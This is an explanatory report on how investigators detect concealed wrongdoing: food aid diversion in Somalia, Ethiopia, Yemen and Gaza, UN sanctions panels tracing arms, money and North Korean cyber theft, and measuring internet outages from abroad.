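Food aid can spoil before it is delivered. USAID OIG's *Emergency Food Assistance* (2026), an inspection by the watchdog of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), found that $2.9 million of food in the agency's $21 million Djibouti stock had spoiled and that most of the stock was at risk. An auditor who only subtracted deliveries from purchases could mistake this loss for theft.

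Trucks then carry the food inland, and armed groups may demand money from them at checkpoints or take the cargo. In September 2008 fighters in Mogadishu stopped a convoy of 35 trucks carrying about 1,230 tonnes of food for the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency. The UN Monitoring Group on Somalia (2010), a team of sanctions investigators, noted that transporters normally sent only 5 or 10 trucks at a time through that part of the city. The transporter later repaid the food in instalments.

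At the end of the journey, a local partner organisation signs for the food. WFP treated this signature as proof of delivery, so a dishonest partner and transporter could sell part of a load and sign for all of it. The chairman of one Somali transport company was married to the president of a charity that was a WFP partner. According to the monitors' sources, colluders typically gave 30 per cent of a load to the partner and local WFP staff, 10 per cent to the transporter, and 5 to 10 per cent to the armed group in control, leaving 50 to 55 per cent for the people in need.

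Officials and camp managers can also add invented families to the list of recipients. *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review by the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, reports that a new register in camps near the city of Baidoa listed 45 per cent fewer households in need than the old one. Some of the missing households were probably fictitious, though others may have moved away.

Cash aid doesn't pass through trucks and warehouses, but the people who run the camps can still take a share of it. A study that U4 cites describes camp owners in Mogadishu and Baidoa taking up to half of each payment. Out of $100, about $10 goes to rent, $10 to security, $10 to staff of the local authority, a charity or the UN, and $20 to the owner as profit. Some residents consider this a reasonable price for a place to live and access to aid, while others call it extortion.

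Families also sell food themselves. WFP (2025), an internal audit of the agency's work in Ethiopia, found that people exchanged rations for soap, milling or transport, and that WFP had not clearly defined how such sales differ from diversion. An aid sack on a market stall therefore does not show diversion by itself, and someone still has to find out how it got there. A diplomat in a Washington Post report, which appears in Martin Plaut's *USAID cuts food aid supporting millions of Ethiopians* (2023), argued that unopened sacks could not have come from families selling part of their rations. But WFP investigators in Somalia had heard that traders bought whole sacks from several families at once, so a sealed sack is only moderate evidence of theft.

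### What remote checks can show

The usual substitute for a donor's own inspection is third-party monitoring, in which a contractor checks deliveries because the donor's staff cannot travel. The contractor's employees visit distribution points, count sacks, interview recipients and send back forms and photographs. Suppose theft occurs at a share *p* of sites, a visiting monitor recognises it with probability *q*, and the contractor visits *n* sites at random. The chance of finding at least one theft is

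1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

With 20 visits and a monitor who recognises theft half the time, the chance of detecting any theft is 40 per cent if it occurs at 5 per cent of sites and over 99 per cent if it occurs at half of them. But if local officials know when the monitor is coming and behave well that day, the monitor might recognise theft only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting any theft when it occurs at half of all sites then drops to 40 per cent.

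Someone at the donor also has to manage the contractor and read its reports. In early 2025 the US government furloughed or suspended about 90 per cent of the staff in USAID's humanitarian bureau. The agency's inspector general said this had undermined third-party monitoring, according to Agri-Pulse's *Gutting of USAID, funding suspension leaves food aid vulnerable*.

Call centres can reach far more recipients than visiting monitors can, but only those with phones. If a partner supplied the phone numbers, the caller may not know who is answering. In 2009, WFP monitors could not visit one Somali camp and certified by telephone that it had received food in September and October. A resident told a private investigator that the camp had received none for five months. The *Report of the External Auditor on WFP Operations in Somalia* (2011), by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, treats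 the certificate as false, although the published evidence against it is a single interview.

Hotlines let recipients report problems that nobody thought to ask about. But a lack of complaints proves little, because camp managers in Somalia have threatened people with eviction, arrest or removal from the aid list.

A geotagged photograph of food sacks includes the coordinates and time that the phone recorded. If that data is genuine, the sacks were there at that moment, but a truck could have taken them away an hour later. GPS trackers and digital delivery receipts have similar limits, and staff don't always use them as planned. In Ethiopia, partners were supposed to scan a code when food arrived, but WFP's own office made most of the confirmations. Comparing separate records was more useful. WFP's auditors found that partners had reported some consignments as fully distributed in April 2025,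 while stock reports from May showed part of the food still in their warehouses.

Biometric registration makes it harder to invent people or register someone twice. The agency scans each person's fingerprints, for example, and a computer compares them with every earlier scan. In Ethiopia, the auditors found 33,391 duplicate records, only 943 of which had been used to collect food. A second scan at the distribution point can confirm that the registered person came, but in May 2025 WFP was still buying the devices for this. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the person needed the aid or was able to keep it, since a camp resident who has to hand over half of a cash payment would still pass the fingerprint check.

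Market monitors look for aid sacks and unusual prices. A large quantity of stolen wheat might push the local price down, but so might a good harvest or families selling their rations. Investigators can also search online shops. USAID OIG's *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia* describes 25 listings that appeared to offer US-branded food for malnourished children. The investigators began looking after a tip and could not verify the quantity or authenticity of the goods.

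Satellite images can show trucks outside a warehouse or damage to its roof, but not what is inside. This matters in disputes such as one that began in Somalia in late 2025, when the United States accused officials of destroying a WFP warehouse and seizing the food, and suspended aid. The Somali government denied it. WFP said that expansion work had partly demolished the building and that no food had been diverted. An image could confirm the demolition, but not what happened to the food. The United States said in late January 2026 that it would resume its support.

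### Somalia: two investigations

The British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported in June 2009 that food aid in Somalia was being stolen, and the UN monitors made wider allegations the following March. WFP's internal investigators had meanwhile estimated how much food reached the markets. They counted 234 tonnes a month in Mogadishu's Bakara market and about 20 tonnes a day in three border towns, out of 9,000 tonnes distributed each month:

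(234 + 20 × 30) / 9,000 ≈ 9%.

WFP rounded this share to 10 per cent. The Indian auditors thought the true share might be higher. The Mogadishu figure came from six shops over six days in one of the five markets the investigators had planned to cover. For the border towns, they used one day of data from one town and six days from each of the others.

The monitors' evidence also had weaknesses. *Bowden* (Mungcal 2010) reported that the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia thought the monitors had too little proof and were endangering aid operations. The monitors put WFP's 2009 transport budget at about $200 million, with three contractors receiving 80 per cent of the business. The auditors found that WFP actually paid about $62 million, with 66 per cent going to those three. The monitors' percentages for how colluders divided a load also don't support reports that more than half of WFP's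 food went missing, because nobody had measured how many loads they divided.

A later investigation, commissioned by the UN secretary-general, found aid diversion in all 55 camps it covered. The New Arab's *EU executive says aid payments for Somalia 'temporarily suspended'* lists landowners, local authorities, security forces and aid workers among those involved. The report leaked in 2023, and the European Union suspended some payments.

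If the investigators chose the camps at random, diversion must have been almost universal. If it had occurred at 95 per cent of camps, the investigators would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of finding it in all 55 camps. But the result is weak evidence of how much aid was lost, because a camp where the manager takes $3 from a $55 payment counts the same as one where the manager takes half. TimesLIVE's *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia* (2023) confirms that the investigators did not try to estimate the total.

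### Ethiopia: a return to the field

In Ethiopia, government officials drew up the lists of recipients and handed out much of the food, so WFP had little idea who received it. War kept USAID's staff out of the northern region of Tigray for 20 months. In 2021 the agency's humanitarian bureau adopted a "no regrets" policy of expanding aid to prevent famine, even though it could not monitor the aid adequately.

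USAID OIG's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) found that three officials oversaw $1.4 billion of emergency food awards, and that one of them handled nearly $1 billion of that, as well as 30 other awards. The bureau relied mainly on online meetings with WFP and the charity Catholic Relief Services, which chose what to share. A staff member said the meetings gave officials "rose-colored glasses". The bureau had not hired a third-party monitor, partly because planning and procurement could take more than two years.

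USAID resumed regular field visits to Tigray in February 2023, and its staff found widespread diversion of food aid there in March. In April, two aid workers told the Associated Press that enough food for 100,000 people was missing from a warehouse in the Tigrayan town of Sheraro, according to The Standard's *UN agency investigating humanitarian food theft in Ethiopia*. USAID staff later visited 63 flour mills in seven regions. CTV News' *US says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia* quotes a donor memo that blamed federal and regional government bodies and said that military units had benefited.

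Knickmeyer reported for the Associated Press that Tigray's authorities had traced the theft of more than 7,000 tonnes of wheat. Ethiopia's government called claims that it was mainly responsible "propaganda". WFP's own investigators later examined three regions and found no evidence that its employees or partners had run a large scheme to steal food before distribution, but did find substantial resale afterwards. WFP's findings conflict less with the donors' than they seem to, because the donors mainly blamed officials and soldiers.

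Independent visits would probably have exposed the problem earlier. USAID eventually found diversion in 6 of the country's 11 regions, and theft on that scale is hard to miss if monitors can arrive without warning. The audit in WFP (2023) left out Tigray because of the conflict and lack of access, so it could not detect diversion there.

### Yemen: a dispute over fingerprints

In 2018, after a growing number of reports that food aid was on sale in Sana'a, Yemen's Houthi-controlled capital, WFP surveyed registered recipients and learned that many had not received their rations. Its monitors also photographed trucks removing food from distribution centres. WFP found fraud by at least one partner organisation, which had ties to the Houthi-run education ministry. The photographs were stronger evidence than a partner's own pictures would have been, because the monitors had no stake in showing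 a successful delivery.

WFP wanted to register recipients biometrically so it would no longer have to trust lists that local officials could manipulate. The Houthis objected that UN control of the data would break Yemeni law, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*. Control of the data mattered beyond aid because a database of millions of identities could also help an armed group find its opponents, or a foreign government find the group's members.

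In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid to 850,000 people in Sana'a. WFP and the Houthis then reached an agreement, but Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* reported in early 2020 that biometric registration had still not begun in Houthi areas.

Better registration would not have stopped the Houthis from seizing aid. In March 2025 they seized a WFP warehouse in the northern region of Saada and took about $1.6 million of supplies, Newsday reported. *Yemen* (Hallam, 2026) describes WFP closing its operations in the Houthi-held north. According to WFP's spring update (2026), 38 of its staff were in detention there.

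### Gaza: conflicting findings

An internal USAID analysis, reported by Reuters in July 2025, found no evidence that Hamas had systematically stolen US-funded supplies in Gaza. It examined 156 incidents of theft or loss that aid partners had reported between October 2023 and May 2025. The State Department rejected the finding and said videos showed Hamas looting. Israel's military said its intelligence showed that Hamas had diverted up to 25 per cent of aid, but Israeli officers told the New York Times that the military had no proof of systematic theft from the UN.

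The USAID analysis doesn't rule out considerable theft by Hamas. Partners could not say who was responsible for 63 of the incidents, and they attributed another 35 to armed actors. They also had reasons not to blame a group that could obstruct their work. The higher Israeli figure is hard to assess because the military did not publish the intelligence behind it.

Some of the disagreement comes from what people count as diversion. Of the trucks that set out from Gaza's crossings between mid-May and early August 2025, the UN's tracking system recorded nearly nine in ten as intercepted. That category included both armed theft and hungry people unloading a truck.

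### Reasons to keep quiet

A partner that reports theft may lose its contract, and an agency that does so may lose a donor's money or an armed group's permission to work. The contractor that checks deliveries often works for the agency whose programme it assesses, and it hopes to keep the job. U4 cites a study from Puntland, in northern Somalia, in which people described auditors and evaluators taking bribes to fabricate results. Local monitors face the greatest danger, because they live among the people they would be accusing.

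Similar concerns have arisen in Sudan. Reuters reported in August 2024 that WFP's inspector general was investigating two senior officials there over allegations of fraud and of concealing from donors how well the agency could deliver food. Even as allegations, these show why a donor should not rely on an agency's account alone.

Donors have their own reasons not to monitor aid closely. USAID staff in Ethiopia said their priority had been "getting resources out the door". Better controls are also expensive. WFP estimated that its reforms in Ethiopia had raised costs by $88.9 million as of June 2024, about a fifth of its direct operational spending there in 2024.

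Agencies argue that stopping aid can kill more people than diversion does, and Ethiopia is a strong example. Knickmeyer reported that none of the 6 million people in Tigray received food aid in May 2023, and that an assessment cited 20 starvation deaths in one town. The countrywide pause in food aid lasted more than five months.

Whether a pause helps recipients overall depends on how much is being stolen and how much the pause would reduce the theft. Suppose a programme sends 100,000 rations a month and loses 30 per cent of them. During a five-month pause, recipients miss 350,000 rations. If reforms then cut the loss to 10 per cent, recipients gain 20,000 rations a month and make up the shortfall in 17.5 months. If thieves had been taking 80 per cent, recipients would miss only 100,000 rations during the pause, and cutting the loss to 10 per cent would make up that shortfall in about six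 weeks. Neither calculation counts the people who die during the pause or the harm an armed group could do with the stolen food.

### Who raised the alarm

Journalists, transporters who talked to UN investigators, and staff returning to the field exposed the large thefts in Somalia and Ethiopia, which routine remote monitoring had not done. In Yemen, WFP surveyed recipients after reports that food aid was on sale, and found that many had not received it. Insiders and complaints also help expose smaller cases. USAID OIG, for example, describes an allegation that led USAID to bar a charity manager in Syria who had diverted food vouchers.

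This record somewhat understates what routine monitoring achieves, because a theft that it stops early rarely becomes a scandal. It also finds many minor problems. At the end of 2024, WFP's Ethiopia office still had 199 unresolved incidents, all from 2023 or the first eight months of 2024. But routine checks depend heavily on the people who compile the lists, sign the receipts and choose the photographs. Some of those people are usually involved in a large scheme, so an outside observer learns more from someone whom those involved do not control, such as a recipient, a rival trader or an inspector who arrives unannounced.

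## UN expert panels as investigators of arms, money and cyber theft

The monitors who investigated stolen food aid in Somalia belonged to one of several UN sanctions panels. Other panels trace guns, aircraft and gold, and one spent years following money that North Korean hackers had stolen. The experts publish the names of the people, companies and governments they hold responsible.

### How a panel works

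When the Security Council imposes sanctions, such as an arms embargo or a freeze on individuals' assets, it can ask a group of experts to report on who is breaking them. The group's mandate usually lasts about a year, after which the Council has to vote to renew it. Five experts signed the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024), and six signed the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which runs to 548 pages with its annexes.

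The experts write to governments, banks, airlines and manufacturers to ask for records, but they can't search a building or force anyone to answer. The Libya panel found that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly breached their duty to cooperate by sending little detail or not replying, but the finding had no automatic consequence.

Panels visit the country if they can. The Sudan panel could not enter Darfur, so it interviewed people there by telephone and travelled to ten other countries, including Chad, where many survivors had fled. The Libya panel reached Libya only in late November 2020, two months before its 15-month reporting period ended.

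Panels have no single standard of proof. They follow guidance from a Security Council working group and try to corroborate each finding with independent sources. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called its standard the highest achievable, but its confidence varied from one finding to another. It "confirmed" some arms shipments and called another "highly probable". It was more than 80 per cent confident that wreckage in pictures came from a Turkish-made Anka drone. It concluded that the Turkish military company SADAT was working in Libya, which SADAT denied, but only "on a balance of probability", meaning more likely than not, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

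The experts offer the accused a chance to reply before publishing an accusation. In 2020 the United States flew a captured Russian-made air defence system out of Libya. The panel asked the United States for a response on 1 July and received one on 21 January 2021 that contained no relevant information. The panel then found that the United States had violated the arms embargo.

A panel sends its finished report to a sanctions committee, which consists of the Security Council's 15 members and works by consensus. The Libya committee received the 2021 report on 18 February and considered it on 5 March. The panel had accused two of the committee's members, the United States and Russia, of breaking the embargo.

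### Supply routes and a death toll in Sudan

The Sudan panel's 2024 report explained how the RSF had obtained howitzers, drones and anti-aircraft missiles that it had not used in Darfur before. Radio Dabanga's *UN Panel of Experts reports on ‘the worst violence in Darfur’* lists arms routes through eastern Chad, southern Libya and the Central African Republic, and a fuel route through South Sudan.

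Flight trackers provided the first evidence on the Chad route. From June 2023 they saw cargo planes from Abu Dhabi land at Amdjarass, a small town in eastern Chad, according to a report carried by allAfrica. The panel gathered information that it thought supported media claims that the planes carried weapons. It described the accusation that military supplies arrived several times a week as "credible", VOV World reported.

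The Emirates denied sending arms and said the planes carried humanitarian aid. According to Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text*, they acknowledged 122 flights and invited the panel to see a field hospital they had built, but flight researchers doubted that one hospital needed so many flights. The two sides therefore disagreed only about the cargo. Flight records can't show what a plane carried, so that part of the panel's finding depended on what people had told it.

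The panel's figure for deaths in El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, is harder to assess. The report's summary gives 10,000 to 15,000 killed without a source, but the report itself attributes the figure to "intelligence sources", according to *Up to 15,000 dead in war-plagued Darfur town, UN experts say*. At the time, ACLED had counted about 13,000 deaths in the whole country. ACLED certainly missed many killings, so both figures could have been reported honestly, but outsiders cannot check how an unnamed intelligence service counted. The panel had much better evidence that the RSF and allied militias had targeted the Masalit, a non-Arab people, because it could compare the accounts of many survivors.

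### Weapons with serial numbers

Many weapon parts carry a serial or batch number. An investigator who finds a numbered part in the debris of a drone can ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask the buyer where it went next, and so on until someone has no records or refuses to answer. Suppose the investigator traces a drone's engine from a European factory to a wholesaler in Asia, then to a trading company that closed last year. The investigator now knows part of the route but not who put the engine in the drone.

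The panel on Yemen has used this method on missiles and drones that the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia. In January 2018 it reported that the remnants came from weapons of Iranian origin that had entered Yemen after the arms embargo began in 2015. The panel did not claim to know who had sent the weapons, but it found that Iran had failed to prevent their supply. In January 2022 it reported that the Houthis were still getting important weapon components from companies in Europe and Asia through chains of intermediaries that hid the final buyer.

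Several findings from Libya show what markings can and can't prove:

- Date. Experts found Russian-made rifle ammunition in positions that Russian mercenaries had left by June 2020. The batch dated from November 2019, so it could not have come from stocks that were in Libya before the embargo.
- Buyer. The maker of a type of mortar bomb confirmed that it had supplied the bombs to the United Arab Emirates, and the panel held the Emirates responsible for their transfer to Libya.
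- Origin. Iranian-made anti-aircraft missiles reached forces that Turkey supported. The panel judged Turkey, not Iran, the highly probable supplier.

### Ships and aircraft bound for Libya

In 2020 a Turkish-backed government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander in the east backed by Russia and the Emirates, among others. Both sides received weapons by ship and plane and tried to hide the deliveries. Ports unloaded at night, or stopped unloading during the 90 minutes of daylight each day when commercial satellites passed over. They also stacked containers to block the view, and armed groups stopped people from posting pictures.

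The UN Panel of Experts on Libya checked each voyage against a list of warning signs and treated a ship as suspect only if it matched more than one. The *Cirkin*, a cargo ship with a Turkish owner, matched nine. It had changed its name and flown a false flag. On 10 June 2020 a European naval mission tried three times to inspect it, and Turkish warships prevented each attempt. The ship docked the next day in Misrata, where the authorities closed the port to all other commercial traffic while it unloaded. The panel concluded that the ship had carried military vehicles. The false flag and the escort are good evidence that someone was hiding the cargo, but the panel needed other evidence to identify it.

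That September, a German frigate stopped the *Royal Diamond 7*, a tanker heading for Haftar's territory, and inspectors boarded it and confirmed that it was carrying jet fuel. The panel considered the fuel a military supply because eastern Libya was importing far more than its civil aircraft needed. Greek authorities then seized it. Most of the suspicious shipments were never inspected this way.

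Aircraft were even harder to stop. Pilots switched off the transponders that broadcast a plane's position, and companies changed the planes' paperwork. One Ilyushin cargo plane had three operators and three national registrations in 18 months. If the UN had put sanctions on one operator, the owner could have leased the plane to another.

### The Kargu-2 drone

The most famous passage in the 2021 report is about Haftar's retreat from western Libya in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". As an example of such a system it named the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. It also mentioned other loitering munitions, which can circle before diving at a target.

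The panel added that these autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". In the next paragraph, it said that combat drones and autonomous weapons had continually harassed Haftar's units as they withdrew.

The panel did not say that a machine had chosen to kill people, though some readers understood the passage that way. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons killed anyone. The word "or" also leaves open the possibility that drones under human control carried out all the attacks on the convoys. The UN declined to comment, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

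The panel listed the Kargu-2 as an illegal transfer from Turkey that it had identified on 27 May 2020. For its account of the fighting, it cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The panel did not specify in the main text which of these supported the claim about autonomy.

The French defence site Theatrum Belli argued that the panel had worked mostly at a distance, from testimony and social media. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it was hard to see how the experts could know that the drones had acted alone. STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but KPBS (2021) described the Kargu-2 as able to operate manually or autonomously. STM's denial is weak evidence, since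 a company accused of this has good reason to play down its drone's autonomy.

The dispute involves several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|
| A Kargu-2 reached Libya | Identifiable wreckage or a clear photograph |
| Turkish-backed forces used it against the retreating fighters | Wreckage at the scene, video or witnesses |
| It could attack without a radio link | Its software, or an independent test |
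| It selected its target without a person | Onboard logs, with radio recordings or the operator's testimony |
| It killed someone | Witnesses, medical records or video of the strike |

Wreckage is good evidence for the first claim and can help with the next. It can't normally show who selected the target, because a drone that can fly in either mode uses the same airframe, camera and processor in both, and the mode is set in software. A surviving memory chip might hold a record of the setting, but the panel mentions none in its account of the fighting.

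Even a recording that showed no radio signal during the attack would not prove that the drone chose its own target. The operator might have marked a truck on a screen before the link ended, leaving the drone to complete the approach. The operator's testimony could help settle the question, though an operator accused of a war crime might prefer to blame the drone.

The panel's account is therefore good evidence that Kargu-2 drones reached Libya and fairly good evidence that Turkish-backed forces used them. It does not establish that any of the drones picked a human target.

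### Stolen cryptocurrency and disguised workers

North Korea has not collapsed, but outsiders have almost as little access to it as to a collapsed state. The UN panel on North Korea investigated sanctions evasion in trade, shipping and finance, and in the panel's last years much of this evasion involved computers. In March 2024 the panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total.

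The evidence usually starts with the blockchain, the public ledger that records every transfer of a cryptocurrency. When thieves empty an exchange, anyone can see the coins leave. The thieves then divide the coins among thousands of addresses, convert them into other currencies and send them through services that mix many people's money. Analysts try to follow the amounts and timings until the money reaches a broker or an exchange that has its customers' names.

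The ledger contains addresses, not names, so it can't show that the thief works for North Korea. Investigators try to identify the thief by comparing the malicious software and servers with those from earlier attacks, and by relying on information from intelligence agencies and security companies. They are therefore often much more certain of the amount stolen than of who stole it.

North Korea also earns money from IT workers who hide their nationality. A North Korean programmer in China or Russia applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed identity. The employer posts a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home, where a paid helper connects it to the internet. The programmer controls the laptop from abroad, so the connection appears to come from the right country. The salary passes through other people's accounts. Many of these workers do the job they were hired for, and their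 employers may notice nothing wrong.

Investigators identify disguised North Korean IT workers through small inconsistencies, such as the same photograph on several CVs, one bank account for several employees, or a dozen company laptops at one address. The panel's March 2024 report cited a UN member state's estimate that this work brings in $250 million to $600 million a year. The panel had no payroll to check the figure against.

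### A veto and a replacement

Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024, and the mandate expired on 30 April. Russia argued that the sanctions needed an end date. It also had a more direct interest in ending the panel, which had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The panel's last report documented several Russian violations, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a commentary critical of both countries.

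That October, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) lists the team's first two reports, one on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia (May 2025) and one on its cyber theft and IT workers (October 2025).

According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the October report put thefts between January and September 2025 at no less than $1.65 billion, including $1.4 billion from a single attack on the exchange Bybit. The US State Department later raised the year's total to over $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The October report drew on government submissions, private companies' intelligence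 and open sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

The team's third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

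These estimates are hard to reconcile. The team estimates that workers in Russia earn an average of about $7,500 a year and that wages in China are often much lower. Even if all 35,600 workers in the lower estimate earned the Russian average, they would make $267 million, well short of the estimated $450 million in revenue. The revenue figure may include better-paid IT workers, some of whom earn $10,000 a month, or the estimates may come from governments that used different methods.

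| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could refuse to renew | An agreement among 11 governments, outside the UN |
| Access | Could ask any UN member for information on the Council's behalf | Uses its members' own information and open sources, and asks other countries to cooperate |
| Credibility | Experts included Russian and Chinese nationals | All its members support the sanctions |

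The MSMT has adopted some of the panel's practices. Before publishing the labour report, it gave 35 countries notice and a chance to respond, and it included replies that contained substantial new information. Its reports could be more detailed than the panel's on some subjects, because its members include governments with large intelligence services and no Russian or Chinese expert has to agree to the text.

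But readers have to trust those governments' information, and some Council members appear to think the team has less authority than a UN panel, according to Security Council Report. North Korea called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea rejected the UN panel's findings too, so its criticism is weak evidence about whether the team's findings are accurate.

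A South Korean human rights group says North Korea's coal and mineral exports have rebounded without UN oversight (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The loss of the expert panel may have contributed, but closer relations with Russia and China could have increased the trade anyway.

### The other panels in late 2026

The panel on Iran has also ended. Russia and China vetoed its extension on 17 September 2026, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the vote had no legal basis because the Council's resolution on Iran's nuclear programme had expired in 2025.

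The Security Council has extended Sudan's panel only until 11 January 2027, and the sanctions only until 11 December 2026 (Xinhua, *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions*, 2026). The United States had wanted to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country, but withdrew the proposal after Russia opposed it and several other members said they preferred an ordinary one-year renewal (Boechat, *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December after US withdraws wider arms embargo*, 2026). Short extensions make it hard for experts to begin a six-month investigation, because their jobs may end within weeks.

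Other panels have more secure mandates. Libya's runs until August 2027, according to UNSMIL's *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026). The Council extended the Yemen panel's mandate until 15 December 2027 and asked for six experts instead of four, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026).

### Names and delays

Panels are slow to report. Analysts had satellite images of suspected bodies in El Fasher within a day or two of the city's fall in October 2025, but the Sudan panel's report on the killings reached the press only the following September. Disputes inside the Council add to the delay. In April 2025 the Council's president had to forward the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025) because the sanctions committee had no chair.

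The 2026 report contained information that satellites could not have provided. Sudan Tribune's *UN experts say Sudan’s RSF commanders ordered rape, killings in El Fasher* (2026) reports that the panel identified the senior commanders and established who was present when the army's base fell. An RSF commander confirmed to the experts that officers had ordered sexual violence against non-Arab women and girls.

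The panel also traced $88,000 in ransom payments through six bank accounts. Families paid roughly $300 to $10,000 for each captive, so the payments covered only about 9 to 290 of the more than 4,000 men detained. But each account has a holder whom a prosecutor can question and a sanctions committee can list.

The evidence behind the names varies in strength. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya accused Erik Prince, the American founder of the security company Blackwater, of helping to supply aircraft for a mercenary operation supporting Haftar. It reasoned that three aircraft had reached the operation before anyone paid for them, and that only Prince, who controlled the companies that owned them, could have arranged this so quickly. Prince denied involvement. The aircraft's ownership is strong evidence of a connection, but the panel inferred his personal role and did not report an order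 from him.

Panels can at least accuse governments on both sides of the Council's usual divisions. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) lists Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey among the countries found in breach of the embargo. A group like the MSMT might find it harder to accuse Italy, which is a member.

Even when a panel names people on strong evidence, little may come of it. Two of the RSF commanders whom the Sudan panel held responsible for El Fasher defected to the army in April and May 2026, and were in Khartoum under an amnesty by the time the report appeared.

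## Measuring internet connectivity from abroad

Outsiders can learn within minutes that a country has gone offline, whereas a UN panel can take most of a year to report on an attack. A country's networks normally exchange signals with the rest of the world all day, so a loss of contact shows up on computers that no local authority controls. The main public monitor of such losses is IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), which began at a research centre in San Diego and moved to Georgia Tech in Atlanta in August 2021, according to CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)*.

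### What IODA, Google and Cloudflare count

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to. If a network withdraws these announcements, the rest of the world has no path to it. IODA collects announcements from about 500 monitoring points and counts the blocks of 256 addresses that remain visible in each country.

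An announced route doesn't guarantee that traffic gets through, so IODA also uses active probing. It sends pings, short messages that most devices automatically echo back, to about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes.

The third signal comes from a network telescope, a large range of internet addresses that nobody uses. Stray traffic arrives there constantly, much of it from machines that scan the internet at random. If traffic from a country's machines stops arriving, they have probably lost their connection.

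Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues (2023), in *Destination Unreachable*, give the rules for IODA's automatic alarms:

| Signal | What IODA counts | Alarm sounds below |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Address blocks visible to at least half of the main monitoring points | 99% of the past 24 hours' median |
| Active probing | Address blocks that respond | 80% of the past 7 days' median |
| Telescope | Different addresses sending stray traffic | 25% of the past 7 days' median |

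The thresholds differ because routing barely changes from day to day, while stray traffic varies a lot. In a country with 400 blocks, the routing alarm would sound if five disappeared, but the probing alarm only if more than 80 stopped responding.

Staff then check the graphs and add events to IODA's list by hand. They require a clear, lasting drop in two signals, or in one signal if an outside source confirms the outage. On 30 June 2022, for example, the routing and probing alarms were both triggered for Sudan during a protest. Stray traffic also fell visibly, but not enough to trigger the telescope alarm. Staff recorded a government-ordered shutdown of about 17 hours.

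Google and Cloudflare measure use more directly. Google publishes the relative use of its services in each country at half-hour intervals, with a delay of at least two hours. Cloudflare's public dashboard, Radar, shows requests to the many websites the company serves and to its DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. These figures can fall because a network has failed, but also because people are asleep, frightened or travelling.

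### What different failures look like

The signals fail in different combinations, which gives analysts a first idea of the cause.

| Cause | Routing | Active probing | Google and Cloudflare traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Often steady at first, because operators have generators | Falls | Falls, and recovers slowly |
| Severed cable, no backup | Usually falls | Falls to near zero | Falls to near zero until someone repairs the cable |
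| Shutdown order | Falls, or stays up if the operator discards traffic instead | Usually falls | Falls abruptly, often on the hour |
| Order to mobile networks only | Little change | Small fall | Large fall |
| Blocked app | No change | No change | Falls for that app's services |

In March 2023, two cyclones struck the Pacific country of Vanuatu. After the first, Google traffic and responses to probes fell while routing held steady, so operators had apparently kept their core equipment running. The second also made some networks disappear from internet routing tables. A week later many people were still offline, according to *IODA* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. In 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only undersea cable and disconnected the whole population, but most countries have several cables and can lose one with little visible effect.

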